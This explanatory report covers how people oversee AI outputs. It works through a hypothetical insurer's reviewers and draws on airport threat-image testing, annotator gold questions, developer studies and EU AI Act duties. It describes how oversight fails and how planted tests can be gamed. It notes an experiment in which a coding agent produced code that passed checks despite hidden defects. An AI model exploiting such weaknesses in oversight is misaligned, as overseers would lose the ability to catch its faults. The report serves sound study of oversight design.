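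UnitedHealth said the algorithm was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. A lawsuit filed in November 2023 alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. That figure probably overstates how often decisions were wrong, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases than average. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that the company's insurance arm had refused 22.7% of requests for such care in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. Other policies could explain the increase, and nobody has published an independent review of the cases showing how many patients left too early.

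Even so, the target is a flawed measure of oversight, because a case manager who noticed that the algorithm had underestimated a patient's needs and acted on it would score worse than one who got a perfect score by following the algorithm without checking. The insurer in the example would create the same problem if it ranked its reviewers by how often they agreed with the AI system, since a reviewer who approved every draft unread would rank first.

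### Moderators and annotators

Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, are only partly comparable to AI reviewers. Software often selects the posts they see, but they mostly judge what people have written. In 2019 The Verge reported on moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, Arizona. Auditors rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and the target was 95% agreement. A moderator who removed the right post for the wrong reason lost points. Moderators feared losing their jobs over their scores, and some disputed individual points with the auditors. One former auditor said moderators had threatened him.

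An audit examines the decision itself, unlike monitoring of gaze or keystrokes. But it measures agreement with one auditor, and a moderator who knows how that auditor interprets an unclear rule has a reason to follow him even when she thinks he is wrong. Lerner and Tetlock would expect conformity in this situation. A high score might then reflect skill at predicting the auditor.

Small samples add to the pressure. If an auditor checks 50 decisions a week, a moderator who agrees with the auditor 95% of the time in the long run will fall below the target nearly every other week by chance. Even a moderator who agrees 97% of the time will miss it about one week in five. The Verge's report doesn't show whether the scoring made moderation better or worse, since nobody compared the same moderators with and without it.

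Data annotators label examples and rate answers to help train AI systems, and some do almost the same work as the insurer's reviewer. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot, including answers about medicine or law, sometimes had as little as three minutes for each task. Contractors said these deadlines made it hard to check answers properly, but Bloomberg did not measure how many errors they missed.

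Some employers track annotators' screens as well as their time. In 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told the people who train its chatbot, Grok, to install software that could record the websites and applications they used and take screenshots. Such software could reveal that an annotator was shopping during working hours. It would be less useful for judging whether she had understood a medical answer she was rating, because a screenshot looks the same whether she read the answer carefully or skimmed it.

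Annotators may also hand their work to another AI system. In 2023, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL hired 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that the workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. Activity monitoring helped the researchers make this estimate, because keystroke records showed whether workers had pasted in their text, and a summary pasted in all at once is suspicious.

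In a follow-up study, the researchers reduced workers' use of AI by about half by asking them not to use it and by disabling copy and paste to make it harder. But when they asked workers not to use AI, the summaries contained less of the essential information.

These workers wrote summaries rather than looking for faults, so AI reviewers may not cheat as often. But the temptation is similar. A reviewer who is judged on speed could paste each draft into a chatbot and ask whether it is correct. This might catch faults she would miss, but it would help much less if the chatbot shared the first system's weaknesses, and the insurer would be paying for a human opinion it didn't get. A screen recorder could catch her doing this on her work computer but not on her phone.

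### What would a log show about a developer's review?

Software developers now oversee AI agents that plan a task, write the code and test it. Their work is useful for studying activity monitoring because it leaves an unusually detailed record. Human review is also common elsewhere. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 86 deployed agent systems found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

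Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee AI agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did much of their oversight beforehand, by setting limits on what the agent could do, agreeing a plan with it and dividing the task into small pieces. Afterwards they reviewed the code, but many used shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. When they lacked the knowledge to judge the code, some simply trusted it.

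Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Agents produce more code than anyone can read closely, and a developer who asks for a correction may have to review everything again. Some developers were much stricter when the code mattered. One said he read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would ask him how it behaved. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Developers elsewhere, or those whose agents work for hours unattended, may behave differently.

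A log of approvals and time spent would be hard to interpret for this kind of work. The examples below draw on those interviews and on *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it.

| What the log records | If she oversaw the agent well | If she did not |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after 20 seconds | She had agreed a detailed plan and written good tests | She saw that the program ran and looked no further |
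| Every changed file opened | She checked how each line behaved | The code was in a language she barely knew, and it looked plausible |
| Twenty messages to the agent | She questioned its design | She kept typing that it didn't work |
| No activity for ten minutes | She was thinking through a difficult case | She was watching videos |

In a real case close to the second row, a developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about shipping a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". A record of what he opened and for how long would have suggested thorough oversight, but he lacked the knowledge to recognise a problem, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

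How often people intervene would not be a fair measure of diligence either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. An employer comparing two developers, each using one of these systems, might conclude that the developer who intervened less was less careful, when her system just needed less review.

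More elaborate monitoring does not obviously solve the problem. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people programmed with a coding agent while sensors recorded their gaze and heart activity and software logged their actions. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code that passed the available checks despite a defect. People usually noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects and remained highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence.

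All the participants knew that equipment was recording them, so being monitored was evidently not enough to make them find the silent defects. But the experiment had no unmonitored group, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse unobserved. It also took place in a laboratory, where nobody's job depended on the code.

The most useful information in a developer's log may be which tests she ran. Suppose an agent writes code to issue refunds that fails only when a customer has already had a partial refund. If she tests it with an ordinary customer, it will pass, however long she studies the result. A test with a partially refunded customer would expose the defect, and a log of that test would be good evidence that she had thought about how the code could fail. But an employer can't judge that by counting her tests. Someone who understands the code has to look at what they tested,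 which takes more of the expert time that the agent was meant to save.

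## Do planted errors test a reviewer better than watching attention does?

The insurer could also test its reviewer with planted errors and count how many she catches. Airports have tested baggage screeners like this for years. Their experience suggests that this is a better test than tracking her gaze, because the score depends on what she catches rather than where she looks. But judging one person fairly takes a lot of planted errors, and people can learn to recognise them.

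### How airports put fake weapons in real bags

Airport screeners search X-ray images of luggage for guns, knives and bombs, and hardly ever see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for industrial inspectors and people monitoring radar.

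*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes a European airport where software added a fake threat to about 2.9% of bags. When a screener suspected something, she pressed a button, and the software immediately showed whether it had planted a fake. If it had, she examined the bag again without the fake; otherwise, staff inspected the bag further.

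European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a similar American system, in which managers check scores monthly and anyone below a secret target has to attend remedial training.

Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on the fakes reflect an ability to find real threats by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item 79% of the time. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise an average screener's detection rate from 79% to about 85%. A much smaller 2017 study by other researchers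 had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another. Nobody appears to have compared gaze scores with the faults that reviewers of AI outputs miss.

But the fakes were easier to find than the real items. A screener who catches 90% of fakes probably catches a smaller share of real weapons, so the score is more useful for comparisons than for estimating how safe the checkpoint is.

### Looking straight at the target and missing it

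*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an eye tracker followed the gaze of 32 students as they searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. In the ordinary version of the task, the students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at 18% of the targets, and they looked at another 14% without reporting them. A camera that checked whether they had looked in the right place would have overlooked nearly half of these misses.

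Helping people look everywhere doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. This feedback didn't make their searches more thorough, and they missed just as many rare targets as without it.

A planted-error test records a miss whether the reviewer was daydreaming, trusted the AI system too much or didn't understand the policy. It therefore tests the whole job more fairly than watching attention does, but it reveals little about why the reviewer missed the error. Gaze data could help explain that. If the reviewer approves a planted refusal without opening the policy, she probably needs more time or a reminder. If she reads the relevant clause and approves the refusal anyway, she may need training.

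### Why people miss more faults when faults are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare than when they appeared about half the time, with a response criterion about 1.8 standard deviations stricter. Their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, so the true shift is probably smaller.

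The effect may be weaker for the insurer's reviewer, who seldom learns whether she was right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got feedback after every answer, presumably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. In some experiments where people sorted items one at a time without feedback, they did the opposite and began to count more of the doubtful items as the rare kind.

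Planting extra targets makes targets less rare, and people then catch more of them. Experiments have had mixed results on whether it also increases false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested planted targets as a replacement for having two people read every mammogram. Their participants searched artificial images for letters in one experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in another. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with discs, hits and false alarms both rose, and participants' ability to tell images with a target from those without stayed about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

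Planted targets improved detection in all four of Becker and colleagues' experiments, without a measurable rise in false alarms. In the last one, detection rose from 69% to 74%. Becker and colleagues think people became better at finding targets, but false alarms were so rare that they couldn't calculate d′. Chen and Howe's study doesn't settle the question either, because only about a dozen people did the initial search in each experiment.

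False alarms matter a great deal when faults are very rare. Suppose the insurer's AI system improves until only one draft in 1,000 is faulty. The reviewer still reads 400 drafts a day, or 10,000 in 25 working days, and ten of those have a real fault. Before the insurer plants anything, she catches 70% of faults and wrongly stops 2% of sound drafts. Planting then makes her quicker to flag but no better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones:

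| In 25 working days | Before planting | With planting |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults caught, of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Sound drafts stopped, of 9,990 | about 200 | about 410 |

She stops about 210 more sound drafts to catch one more fault. The insurer should therefore record how many sound drafts she stops, and could plant some drafts that look odd but are correct. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate false alarms at the airport they studied, because its system didn't separate them from stops made for other reasons, such as too much liquid in a bag.

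Planting errors might not help the insurer's reviewers catch many more faults anyway. Plants made up one in six images in Becker and colleagues' first experiment and about 42% in Chen and Howe's. An employer would be unlikely to plant that many, and few studies have tested targets rarer than 1%. A better reason for the insurer to plant errors is to find out how many faults its reviewers miss.

### A hundred faults in 25 days

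If one draft in 1,000 is faulty, the reviewer sees a real fault about every two and a half days and would need 250 working days to see 100. Rechecking the drafts she approved would also be a slow way to find the faults she missed, because if she catches 80% of faults, 1,000 approved drafts contain on average only 0.2 missed faults.

If the insurer plants faults in 1% of her drafts, she sees four a day and reaches 100 in 25 working days. Suppose she catches 80 of them. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

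margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

where p is the share she caught and n is the number planted. Here the margin is about 8 percentage points, so her true rate for this kind of fault is probably between 72% and 88%.

| Planted faults | Working days, at 4 a day | Margin if she catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | ±18 points |
| 100 | 25 | ±8 points |
| 400 | 100 | ±4 points |
| 900 | 225 | ±3 points |

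This is precise enough to reveal a failing process. If she catches only 20 of the first 40 planted faults, the insurer knows after ten days that review is not working as intended. Pooling results from ten similar reviewers, with 100 planted faults each, would give a margin of about 2.5 points for the team. The insurer could then compare mornings with afternoons, or one screen layout with another. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, cites a study that used projected threats in this way and found that screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. An airport can respond by changing how long screeners sit at the machine.

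The same numbers are a poor way to rank individual reviewers. Suppose 20 reviewers would each catch 80% of faults in the long run. After 100 planted faults each, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 15 points by luck alone. To have an 80% chance of telling a reviewer who catches 80% of faults from one who catches 85%, the insurer would need to plant about 900 faults for each reviewer, which would take most of a year.

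The airport data support the same conclusion. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A common recommendation is a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first impression and 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone. On average, a screener had to see 125 fakes for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The typical screener saw 345 in six months.

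Scores also became less reliable as screeners improved, because when nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, their scores differ little. By the last six months of the study, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 fakes, and 82% of screeners had not seen that many. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger also found scores unreliable for carry-on bags, though not for checked luggage. If the insurer's reviewers differ about as much as these screeners did, the insurer would need around 54 working days of planted faults before a score should affect anyone's job.

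### When a fake looks like a fake

A screener can do well on the test by learning to recognise the fakes instead of the weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way. Sometimes the software had placed a weapon so that it seemed to pass through a solid object, or put a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the fake lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

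The effect on scores seems to be small. In a follow-up experiment for *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same images. Fakes that lined up badly with the objects around them were easier to find. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of the fakes instead of 11.7%.

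Text may be harder to fake than an X-ray. An employee who invents an unjustified refusal might write something cruder than the AI system would, or use a phrase the system never uses. The insurer could avoid this by reusing real faults from earlier drafts with new names and amounts. But it can only reuse faults that somebody has found, so the test would never include the kind that everyone misses.

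The kind of fault the insurer plants matters. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people searched for two kinds of target, but all the planted ones were of one kind. They got better at finding that kind and no better at finding the other. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which planting a water bottle in 44% of images did nothing to help people find a rare gun. If the insurer plants only wrong sums, it shouldn't expect the reviewer to catch more unjustified refusals, and it can't tell from her score whether she does.

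Planted targets don't always help, even when designers try to match them to the real ones. *CCTV*, a study in the *Security Journal*, had 73 people watch 90 minutes of video from an industrial plant. Some also saw inserted objects, which for one group were related in meaning to the events they were watching for. The researchers saw signs of better alertness, but the differences were not statistically significant.

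Reviewers may also come to remember the fakes. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over four years. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from greater skill and how much from familiarity with the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them every year.

### Known-answer items and mystery shopping

Companies that hire people to label data for AI systems already use a version of this test. They mix in items whose correct answers they know, often called gold questions, and may remove workers who get too many wrong. In 2011 the labelling company CrowdFlower described a way to generate these items automatically by altering correct data to introduce common types of error. The insurer could do the same by changing one figure in a sound draft.

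Workers can learn to spot these items, especially if they compare notes. In 2018 Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini showed how workers could use a browser plug-in to share what they had seen and work out which questions were probably gold. The attack works because an employer has only a limited set of gold questions and reuses them. Ten reviewers who sit together could do the same by talking, so the insurer should give them different planted drafts and retire each one after a few uses.

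The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests something similar for people who review automated decisions. *Human review*, part of its advice on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to ensure that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The wording is a little unclear, but the aim is presumably to create cases where the reviewer should disagree with the AI system. The ICO presents this as an option, not something it expects of every organisation, and sets no pass mark or number of tests. It does expect organisations to log overrides and give reviewers a manageable caseload.

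Recruitment is a good setting for testing reviewers with planted errors. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how a hiring manager may carefully weigh a successful candidate's answers but reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. An employer could invent a strong applicant, attach a low score and see whether the manager reads the application. A log would record a human decision whether or not the manager read it. That difference matters to the ICO, whose draft guidance says human involvement must be active rather than tokenistic, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

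### Keeping planted faults away from customers

Unlike a fake gun, which exists only on the screener's monitor, a fake refusal could be sent to a customer. The insurer's software would have to hold back every planted draft, even if the reviewer approved it. If the insurer made the draft by altering a real one, the original would still need a review. The insurer should also keep planted drafts out of the data it uses to train the AI system or measure its accuracy.

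A less obvious risk arises when the reviewer flags a real fault. If the software replies that it didn't plant anything, she may conclude that the draft is fine. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see fake threats can make this mistake, which is one reason they think airports still need covert tests with real objects. The insurer could prevent it by requiring a second person to check every flagged draft that has no planted error.

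Reviewing four extra drafts a day takes about five minutes at the reviewer's usual pace. Writing realistic faults and regularly replacing them probably takes more work, since it requires someone who knows the policies well. Any extra false alarms also add work.

Reviewers may also feel that their employer is trying to trap them. The insurer can reduce this by telling them that it plants faults, roughly how often, and who sees the results, without revealing which drafts are fake. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets in advance, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. Becker and colleagues write that some airport screeners have said projection made their work more engaging, so people don't necessarily resent being tested this way. They would have more reason to resent an unfair test, such as one where the insurer planted an unjustified refusal without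 giving them the policy.

### Feedback for learning or scores for discipline

The simplest use of a planted fault is to show it to the reviewer as soon as she misses it. She can use this feedback on the next draft, and she almost never gets it for real faults. The feedback is useful after a single miss, whereas a score isn't very informative until it covers hundreds of planted faults.

Becker and colleagues' experiment does not clearly show that feedback on planted targets improves detection. People who received feedback found 75% of targets overall, and those who received none found 68%. But planting did not improve the feedback group's detection significantly more than the other group's, so the feedback group may have been better at the task already. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because a planted target can't change what people expect if they never notice it.

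An employer can also use the results to improve training for everyone, if someone collects them. GAO found that results from some American airports had not reached the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This gap limited the security agency's ability to use the results for training, and the agency has since acted on GAO's recommendation to fix it.

Disciplining a reviewer requires much stronger evidence. Suppose the insurer gives a warning to any reviewer who catches fewer than 15 of 20 planted faults in a week. A reviewer who catches 80% in the long run would get a warning about one week in five. She could protect herself by flagging anything doubtful, which would raise her score but delay hundreds of sound drafts. She and her colleagues would also have a reason to warn each other about the planted faults they had spotted.

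An employer can't ignore the scores forever, though. A reviewer might see several hundred varied, realistic planted faults and be coached on the ones she missed. If she still catches far fewer than her colleagues while stopping at least as many sound drafts, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation, and the insurer would have good reason to give her different work.

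## How should human reviewers of AI outputs be staffed and supervised?

Even an excellent reviewer will miss faults that she has no time to look for. Suppose the insurer's AI system drafts 4,000 replies a day, and checking one properly, including a look at the policy, takes two minutes. Checking them all takes about 133 hours, so the insurer needs 27 reviewers on duty if each reviews for five hours a day. If it allows only 30 seconds per draft, it needs seven.

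| Time per draft | Hours of review a day | Reviewers on duty | Drafts per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 33 | 7 | about 570 |
| 45 seconds | 50 | 10 | 400 |
| 1 minute | 67 | 14 | about 290 |
| 2 minutes | 133 | 27 | about 150 |

A reviewer who needs 90 seconds to check the policy cannot do so when she has 30 seconds per draft, even if a gaze monitor confirms that she looked at the text the whole time.

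Twenty extra reviewers cost a lot more than seven cameras, so the insurer has to decide what the extra time is worth. One draft in fifty is faulty, or 80 a day. If reviewers catch half of these with 30 seconds per draft and 80% with two minutes, the larger team stops 24 more faults a day, just over one for each extra person. That may be a good use of money if the faults are wrongly refused medical claims, but not if they are spelling mistakes. These detection rates are invented, but the insurer could measure its own by planting known faults and varying the review time.

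Volume targets can leave reviewers with less time per case than the staffing plan allows. The EDPS describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 to reclaim supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. Video surveillance would probably have shown these staff working hard, even though they weren't reviewing the notices properly.

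The insurer can also have reviewers spend more time on some drafts than on others. If 1,000 of the 4,000 drafts are for refused or reduced claims and the rest are routine, spending three minutes on each of those 1,000 and 30 seconds on each routine draft would take 75 hours, or 15 reviewers. That is only one more reviewer than the insurer would need to spend a minute on every draft.

### Breaks and other work

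Five hours of review a day is an assumption, since nobody appears to have tested how long people can review AI drafts before they miss more faults. The evidence on breaks comes from more monotonous jobs. Ten-minute breaks kept detection almost constant over three half-hour watches at Fort Bliss. EU aviation security rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image checking, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. The same pattern would give a reviewer five hours of review in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift.

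She may not need breaks that often, because she sets her own pace and her material varies more than X-rays do. The insurer could start with, say, 45-minute spells and pool the results of planted faults across the team to see whether reviewers miss more towards the end of a spell.

The insurer's reviewer could spend some of the remaining time on other work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that overseers gradually lose their skills because the AI system does the work that used to keep them in practice. It recommends regular work without the system, much as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. The article has no data on how quickly reviewers lose their skills, but the remedy is easy to try. She could write some replies from scratch and deal with complaints about drafts that she or her colleagues approved. The complaints would also give her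 feedback on real faults, which she rarely gets otherwise.

Rotation over months is meant to keep overseers from coming to share the interests of the institution they are checking. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit their terms for this reason. Term limits make more sense for auditors than for the insurer's reviewers, who need time to learn the policies.

### What twelve graders did when asked to oversee

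In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how people review AI outputs, using four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had experience grading students. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI system's. They soon realised they could not finish this way. Many found it frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. They then thought of ways to check only some of the answers. These included checking answers given full marks or none, where they expected the system to do worse, and checking the answers of students who had narrowly failed. Some preferred answers that were easy or fun to check.

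The participants then designed the software they would have liked. They grouped unusual answers together, asked for information about the AI system's confidence, and added reminders to take breaks. Two groups left out the button for accepting each answer because it encouraged them to regrade everything.

Faas and colleagues interpreted these ideas using SMART, a theory of work design that says good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. A reviewer who understands her role, chooses which cases to examine closely and discusses odd ones with colleagues should therefore be more motivated than one who only clicks "approve".

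The study is weak evidence about error detection because it did not measure how many grading errors people found. Some of the participants' wishes could make oversight worse. Two groups wanted the AI system to have a friendly human or animal character, which Faas and colleagues warn could increase bias or over-reliance.

The workshops show that the insurer has to decide whether the reviewer's job is to vouch for every draft or to find out where the system goes wrong. For the first job she needs time to check every draft, and for the second she should be free to concentrate on the drafts most likely to reveal errors. If she has to approve 400 drafts but has time to check only 100, her signature on the other 300 is very weak evidence that they are sound.

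### Judging the claim before seeing the draft

A reviewer who reads a well-written draft refusal first may find it hard to imagine paying the claim. The insurer could show her the claim and the policy, ask whether she would pay, and only then show her the draft. The EDPS mentions similar arrangements in radiology and thinks they can reduce automation bias. It also describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

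That experiment is good evidence of the problem, but it did not test whether an independent first judgement solves it. A reviewer could still abandon a correct decision after seeing that the system disagrees. Deciding a claim from scratch also takes longer than checking a draft, so the insurer might have reviewers do this only for a sample of refusals.

Such a sample would also measure automation bias without a camera. Suppose reviewers would pay 12 of 200 claims the AI refused when they judge the claims before seeing its draft, but only 2 of 200 similar claims when they see the draft first. The difference suggests that the drafts are swaying them. Someone with more time would then have to work out which decisions were right, since the drafts might have corrected the reviewers' mistakes.

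### When a second reviewer helps

The EDPS distinguishes two forms of the four-eyes principle. In the sequential form, a second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel form, both judge the case without knowing what the other decided. The insurer should usually prefer the parallel form, because a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a draft has a reason to skim it.

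If two reviewers each catch 70% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91%. But people tend to miss the same difficult faults. If each reviewer catches 95% of the easier half and 45% of the harder half, which also averages 70%, together they catch about 85%. Two reviewers would also stop more sound drafts than one would, because either can raise a false alarm.

A second three-minute review of all 1,000 refusals would take ten more reviewers. A second review of only 200 would take two, and the insurer could choose the refusals that involve the most money or the sickest customers. If the insurer also includes some refusals picked at random, it can compare the faults each reviewer found and estimate how many both missed. That estimate will be too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

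### Sampling, and reducing review in stages

The insurer could also leave some drafts unchecked. If it reviewed one in ten of the 3,000 routine drafts, at two minutes each, and still spent three minutes on every refusal, it would need 12 reviewers. But if the routine drafts contain 20 faults a day, about 18 would reach customers unreviewed.

The EDPS worries that sampling may miss errors that mostly affect a particular group, such as customers who write in a second language. It recommends using representative samples, checking more often where the risk is high or the system is unsure, and using what reviewers find to improve both the system and the reviewers' training. The insurer should also check a random sample of the drafts the system is confident about, or it won't find out when that confidence is misplaced.

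An employer could also start by reviewing everything and reduce review in stages. Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, and the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The clinic might set three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
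2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The design is sensible, but the early stages include too few patients to establish much about safety. If the physician finds no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician would notice every error, but someone who has just approved 80 good prescriptions in a row may check the next one less carefully.

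That uncertainty is acceptable for mild acne treatments, where a mistake will seldom do serious harm, but not for refusals of medical claims. The insurer's system would also produce 500 drafts in about an hour, so the insurer should base each stage on how many faults reviewers find over weeks, not just on the number of cases. It would need a rule for returning to full review when errors rise, and should start again from the first stage whenever it changes the AI model.

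### Authority to stop the system

Finding a fault does little good if the reviewer is afraid to act on it. The EDPS notes that people may let an output stand because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later turns out to be right. In some of the Polish employment offices that used the profiling algorithm, local managers discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding it.

Australia's truck regulator offers a model for a stronger rule. The National Heavy Vehicle Regulator's *Fatigue and Distraction Detection Technology (FDDT)* (2024), a guide for companies that monitor drivers, includes a template that gives drivers "absolute authority to stop" when they feel unsafe, without asking a supervisor first. The insurer could likewise let any reviewer hold a draft, which should take no more effort than approving it. It could also let her pause all drafts of one kind if she keeps finding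 the same fault in them. A colleague with more time could then decide whether to restart the system.

Reviewers with formal authority may still not use it. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations from an AI system than unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If the insurer's managers celebrate low payouts, a reviewer may notice an unjustified refusal and not press the stop button.

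### If the insurer monitors reviewers anyway

An employer that has done all this may still want some monitoring, and must then decide what happens to the data. The Australian guide is useful because it covers cameras that employers already use. Its advice draws on 28 interviews with transport companies, technology suppliers, police and others, so it reflects experience and opinion more than measured results.

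A live alert is less intrusive than a stored record. Some truck cameras record only when they detect a problem, while others film continuously, which raised privacy concerns among some interviewees. The insurer's software could return an unread draft to the reviewer without storing anything about her gaze. Alerting only the reviewer might lose some of the benefit, since fatigue events in the Australian truck fleet fell most when the employer also received the alerts. But that employer could send a replacement for a driver who was falling asleep, whereas a supervisor has much less reason to intervene when a reviewer glances away for ten seconds.

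If the insurer does store data, it could let the reviewer keep her own data and give managers only pooled results. She could then find out whether she reads more carefully after a walk, without having to explain a bad afternoon to her manager. Managers could still see if the whole team was skipping the policy documents on Fridays. Pooling protects people only in a fairly large group, because in a team of three everyone can guess whose figures changed.

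The insurer also has to decide whether a bad result leads to coaching or discipline. Coaching reduced risky driving in the American trial, and the companies in the Australian guide reported that very few incidents required discipline. Yet the guide's template policy allows employers to use the data in performance evaluations after "repeated instances" of fatigue or distraction. At the insurer, that exception could become the norm, because a reviewer who often looks up to think would trigger repeated alerts while doing her job well. It would be safer to keep gaze data out of evaluations altogether and to protect reviewers who report their own mistakes.

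Reviewers should help write these rules before the insurer buys the equipment. The guide distinguishes between telling workers about a decision and consulting them while they can still change it. Companies said they would have succeeded sooner if they had consulted more, and they recommended running a small pilot first. Reviewers have little reason to trust a policy based on the guide's template, because it lets the company change the policy at any time, although a note tells employers to check this against workplace surveillance law.

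### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers and employers

In the European Union, the AI Act settles some of these choices. The current text of its main rule on human oversight, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

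According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

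This division of duties leaves a gap. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn the reviewer not to trust every draft, but the insurer sets her workload at 400 drafts a day.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of such systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

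It is also unclear whether the insurer's drafting system would count as high-risk. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but doesn't mention replies to claims. The classification would depend on what the system does in practice, and the insurer should record the reasons for its conclusion. If the system isn't high-risk, Articles 14 and 26 won't require anyone to review its drafts.

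### When the monitor is itself high-risk AI

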